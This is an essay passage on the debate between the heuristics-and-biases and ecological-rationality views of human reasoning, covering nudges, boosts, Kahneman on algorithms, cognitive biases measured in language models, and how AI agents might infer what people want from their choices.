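Stich answered with examples of rats and toads. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. After one such experience the rats avoided that taste, and other laboratories found the same even when the illness came twelve hours later. In the wild, many of a rat's illnesses presumably have nothing to do with what it last ate, so the rule may usually blame the wrong cause, but it can still be a good rule. Suppose that a new food is to blame for one illness in ten, and that a rat loses 1 unit of nourishment by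 giving up a harmless food and 50 by eating a poisonous one again. The rat then loses at most 1 unit by avoiding the food and 5 on average by eating it again, so it is better off avoiding the food even though the food is harmless nine times in ten.

One species of toad learns after a single bad experience not to eat a certain noxious millipede. This rule works very well in the toad's habitat. But if an experimenter rolls metal pellets past the toad, it will eat them until it is too full to jump.

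The rat example supports Gigerenzer's view that a rule is better judged by its success in the world than by whether each belief it produces is true. The toad example supports those who worry about bias, because it shows that a rule can work very well in its usual environment and fail disastrously in another. Stich thought that many human errors are like the toad's, and that modern life is full of problems our ancestors never met. Gigerenzer would answer that the laboratory is often the unfamiliar environment. That answer is reasonable for the Linda problem but weaker for the positive mammogram, since patients now receive such results outside any laboratory.

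### Do the two camps really disagree?

Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002) argued in *Ending the Rationality Wars* that most of the dispute disappears once the rhetoric is removed. They compared the heuristics-and-biases programme with evolutionary psychology, in which they included Gigerenzer as well as Cosmides and Tooby, and distinguished each side's core claims from the rhetorical ones it sometimes made.

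| | Heuristics and biases | Evolutionary psychology |
|---|---|---|
| How people do | On many problems about probability, people regularly depart from the norms. | On many problems about probability, people follow the norms. |
| Why | People rely on heuristics that sometimes cause severe errors. | People have mental mechanisms that evolved to handle information in the forms our ancestors met, such as counts. |
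| Exaggeration | Untrained people have nothing but faulty heuristics. | There is no need to worry about systematic irrationality. |

The claims in the top two rows are compatible, because people can do badly on many problems and well on many others. Samuels and colleagues went further and argued that Gigerenzer's side must accept the other side's main claim. If natural frequencies improve people's reasoning, and doctors benefit from learning to convert probabilities into counts, then people must have been making mistakes without that help. Both sides also used probability theory to decide which answers were better.

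Samuels and colleagues asked whether the two sides might be judging different things. A researcher can assess either a person's answer or the mental mechanism that produced it, and can use any of four standards: the rules of logic and probability, accuracy on the problems the mechanism is now used for, accuracy on the problems it evolved to solve, or the best performance possible within its limits. This gives eight kinds of verdict. For example, a doctor who says that a woman with a positive mammogram has a 75 per cent chance of cancer has given a bad answer by the rules of probability, but the mechanism behind that answer might do well with the kind of information it evolved to use. They found no real disagreement between the two sides about any of the eight.

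Gigerenzer replied that the two sides disagree about what counts as good reasoning. He said the earlier account had missed this by treating the dispute as one about how rational people are, with one side calling the glass half empty and the other half full.

Each framing is right about different experiments. In the mammography problem, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage scored answers by Bayes' rule, so they agreed with Kahneman and Tversky about the norm and found a way to help people meet it. In the Linda problem, if people took "probable" to mean "plausible", then asking how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description is a new question, and better answers to it don't show that the old ones were wrong. When a firm launches a new product, nobody can calculate the right decision, so nobody can measure how far the firm's choice falls short of it.

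The choice of framing most affects how we judge human intelligence when the norm is in doubt. When both sides agree on the norm, they accept that people fail to meet it but disagree about why, and the explanation affects what anyone should do about it.

### Nudges and boosts

Thaler and Sunstein's remedy for predictable errors is the nudge, a way of presenting options that steers people towards one of them without forbidding the others. A company might enrol its staff in a pension unless they opt out, so that those who had not joined out of inertia stay in for the same reason. Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff favour "boosts", which give people a skill or clearer information and leave the decision to them.

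A health service that wants to help women decide about breast screening could send each woman a letter with an appointment already booked, and many who would otherwise never get round to it will go. Or it could send her counts of what happens to 1,000 women who attend and 1,000 who don't. The counts are better only if she reads and understands them, and the booked appointment is better only if the service knows that she should attend. Whether she should depends partly on how she feels about false alarms.

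Some writers drew large political conclusions from the experiments. Gigerenzer quotes the philosopher J. D. Trout, who wrote in 2005 that "the Enlightenment vision is profoundly mistaken". Governments took more practical steps. Britain set up a Behavioural Insights Team, and Barack Obama put Sunstein in charge of reviewing federal regulation.

Whether nudges work is a separate question, and the evidence that they do has weakened. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 212 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which puts the average nudged person further in the intended direction than about 67 per cent of people who weren't nudged. They also saw signs of publication bias. If a hundred teams test a nudge that does nothing, a few will find a benefit by chance, and a reader who sees only those few results will think the nudge works. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues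 corrected for this bias in 2022, the average effect fell to 0.04, which puts the average nudged person ahead of about 52 per cent of the others.

Gigerenzer, a party to the dispute, says Maier and colleagues found no benefit in any domain. That slightly overstates their result, because they also found that effects varied a good deal between studies, so some nudges may work even if the average one hardly does. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided publication bias by collecting the trials that two large American nudge units had run, published or not. In 126 trials on 23 million people, nudges raised the behaviour they targeted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. This effect is small, but a nudge such as a reminder letter costs very little.

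A nudge can also raise the number of registered organ donors without raising the number of donations. Countries where everyone is a donor unless they opt out have far more registered donors, and Thaler and Sunstein blamed the shortage of organs partly on inertia. But a comparison cited by Gigerenzer found no difference in actual donations between 17 OECD countries with opt-out rules and 18 with opt-in rules. A study of five countries that switched to opt-out found more potential donors but no more donations. Spain has the highest rate of actual donors, and its rate rose only after the government paid for hospital facilities, built a transplant network and trained staff to talk to families, who usually make the final decision.

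Boosts have also had disappointing results. In 2014 Daniel Fernandes and colleagues reviewed 201 studies of financial literacy and found that teaching it explained about 0.1 per cent of the variation in people's financial behaviour, although later reviews of randomised experiments were more encouraging. Natural frequencies help more, but most people given them still get the Bayesian answer wrong.

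Each framing is also compatible with more policies than either side suggests. A busy employee who accepts the default pension may be using her limited attention well, so someone who follows Simon can approve of good defaults. Someone who thinks people make systematic errors can still want schools to teach statistics.

### Kahneman on robots, Jordan on society

Another way to judge human intelligence is to compare it with machines, as Kahneman did in remarks to a conference of economists in September 2017, later published as *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019). He called the brain a wonderful computer "made of meat" and saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do.

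Kahneman, though best known for his work on bias, thought that most human errors are random noise, and he admitted that he might be partly responsible for people's habit of blaming bias instead. His evidence was that an equation fitted to a clinician's own judgments predicts outcomes better than the clinician does. Suppose that her rule, applied consistently, would have a correlation of 0.5 with her patients' outcomes, but that mood and fatigue account for 36 per cent of the variance in her judgments. Her actual judgments will have a correlation of only 0.4 (0.5 × √0.64). The equation predicts better because it applies her rule without the variation caused by mood and fatigue.

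In this example the clinician knows something worth copying but applies it inconsistently. Kahneman concluded that organisations should replace people with algorithms where they can, and elsewhere make people follow a fixed procedure.

A novelist planning a love triangle between two people and a robot asked Kahneman how the robot would differ from the people. He answered that it would be better at statistics, less attached to stories, more emotionally intelligent and wiser. By wisdom he meant taking a broad view, whereas people consider one decision at a time, like the participants who took the certain gain, gambled on the loss and never added the two together.

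Kahneman, commenting on a chapter by Colin Camerer, liked its proposal to use machine learning to search large data sets for influences on behaviour that current theories miss. Camerer had also proposed thinking of human limits as the faults of a badly run learning program. An overconfident person might be like a program that overfits, if she judges her rule by the cases she learned it from and never tries it on new ones. Kahneman agreed only in part, because he thought human judgment works quite differently from the processes that make software overconfident.

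The computer scientist Michael Jordan (2025), in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, objects to using one person's mind as the baseline, because much of human intelligence comes from society and culture. He describes a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of human writing, as a "collectivist" artifact that is as much like a culture as like a person. He adds that some uncertainty comes from other people who know more than you do and have reasons to hide it. A buyer's skill at Bayes' rule won't make a used-car dealer reveal a faulty gearbox, but a warranty or some other arrangement can give the dealer a reason to be honest.

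Hortal notes that the economist Vernon Smith took a related view. Smith located ecological rationality in markets, which pool knowledge scattered among many people, whereas Gigerenzer looks to evolution.

Nearly all the experiments in this dispute tested people one at a time, so people may do better than the results suggest when they can consult friends, experts and reference books. But asking others helps only if one of them knows better. Nearly all the doctors David Eddy questioned gave roughly the same wrong answer about mammograms, so a second opinion would probably have been wrong too.

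### Biases in machines

Language models do not need to save mental effort as a tired student does, yet many of their answers show human biases. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, gave 12 models 200 anchoring problems each, in which an irrelevant number appeared before a request for an estimate. They reported anchoring rates of 42 per cent for GPT-4, 39 per cent for Claude 3, 44 per cent for Gemini 1.5 and 51 per cent for the larger Llama 3. These models date from 2023 and 2024, several generations ago.

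In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with experiments originally designed for people, covering several model families in different versions and sizes. On questions about beliefs, which have correct answers, the large advanced models often answered rationally. On questions about preferences, the answers became more human-like as the models became larger or more advanced. Telling a model to decide rationally reduced the biases.

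AI models that act for people can also be nudged. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) had AI agents choose between products and found that changing how the options appeared shifted their choices predictably and substantially. They called the agents "strongly biased choosers", although the agents don't have the cognitive limits that shape human bias. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep et al., June 2026) reported a test of leading models on a decision task adapted from research on people.

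One explanation, given in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), is that models probably pick up people's biases because they learn mostly from what people have written. The paper adds that models trained on artificial data might avoid these biases and acquire new ones. Bini and colleagues' results on preferences fit this explanation, since a model that imitates human writing better should also imitate human tastes better.

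Wu and colleagues propose that people and models share a constraint. A typical language model processes text from left to right, and each word can draw only on the words before it, so an early number can affect everything that follows. Wu and colleagues offer a proof that this number, the anchor, must have some influence. But the proof directly shows that the number reaches the model's internal state, and it relies on an approximation to conclude that the answer changes. It also doesn't explain an anchoring rate of 40 per cent, because it shows only that the influence is above zero.

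Wu and colleagues also tested the idea on people. Among 289 participants, an anchor shifted estimates more when it came before the background information than when it came after. They put the difference at 0.52 standard deviations, within the 0.35 to 0.55 their theory predicted, but the averages and spreads they report imply about 0.8, above that range. Their other experiment, with 175 people, is more useful. The order mattered more when participants had to remember six digits instead of two, and it mattered least for those with the best working memory. This is good evidence that limited memory contributes to anchoring in people, and it doesn't depend on any comparison with machines.

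A bias that people and models share therefore reveals little about why people have it. Whether people neglect base rates to save effort or out of carelessness, their writing will contain the same neglect, and a model can learn it without having any effort to save. A bias that disappears in large models is more informative. These models often answer questions about beliefs correctly after training on the same human writing that contains the errors, so that writing must also contain enough to learn the correct method. This fits the evidence from teaching, which suggested that people who get Bayesian problems wrong mostly lack a skill.

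Differences between people persist when they delegate decisions to AI agents. In *Agentic Interactions*, a 2026 experiment, people wrote instructions for AI agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and they depended on who had written the instructions. Enke and Graeber, who attribute many odd human choices to the complexity of the decision, have a 2026 working paper on AI agents, *The Cognitive Economics of Agentic AI*.

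### Learning what people want from what they choose

In his 2017 remarks, Kahneman imagined a program that watches a person's choices and then chooses for her. He expected it to choose better than she does because it would be free of noise. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such agents will have to work out what their users want.

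Removing the noise is the easy part. The price a person puts on a gamble can be written as

price = what it is worth to her + systematic error + random error.

If a program records the prices a student will pay for many similar gambles, her random errors average out, but her average price still combines her preferences with any systematic error. If she pays $14 for a 5 per cent chance of $100, she may like long shots, be miscalculating, or both. Her choices would look the same in each case, so a program that copies her average choice will also copy any systematic mistake.

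A program can't work out what a person wants just by watching her for longer. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them, and that preferring the simplest combination doesn't pick out the right one. The same choices could come from a person who wants exactly what she gets or from one who wants the opposite and always chooses wrongly. The program therefore has to start with an assumption about how people make mistakes, and the two framings supply different ones. If it assumes that choices which violate expected utility are errors, it won't buy the ticket for a student who enjoys long shots, but if it assumes that choices reveal tastes, it will overpay on behalf of a student who was guessing.

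Other evidence can distinguish the two. The program could tell her what the ticket pays on average, ask her to price the same sums with the risk removed, as Oprea did, or ask her why she wants it. If she changes her mind after seeing the average, she was probably miscalculating, so the program should tell her such facts before it buys. If she sticks to her price, that is a reason to buy the ticket.
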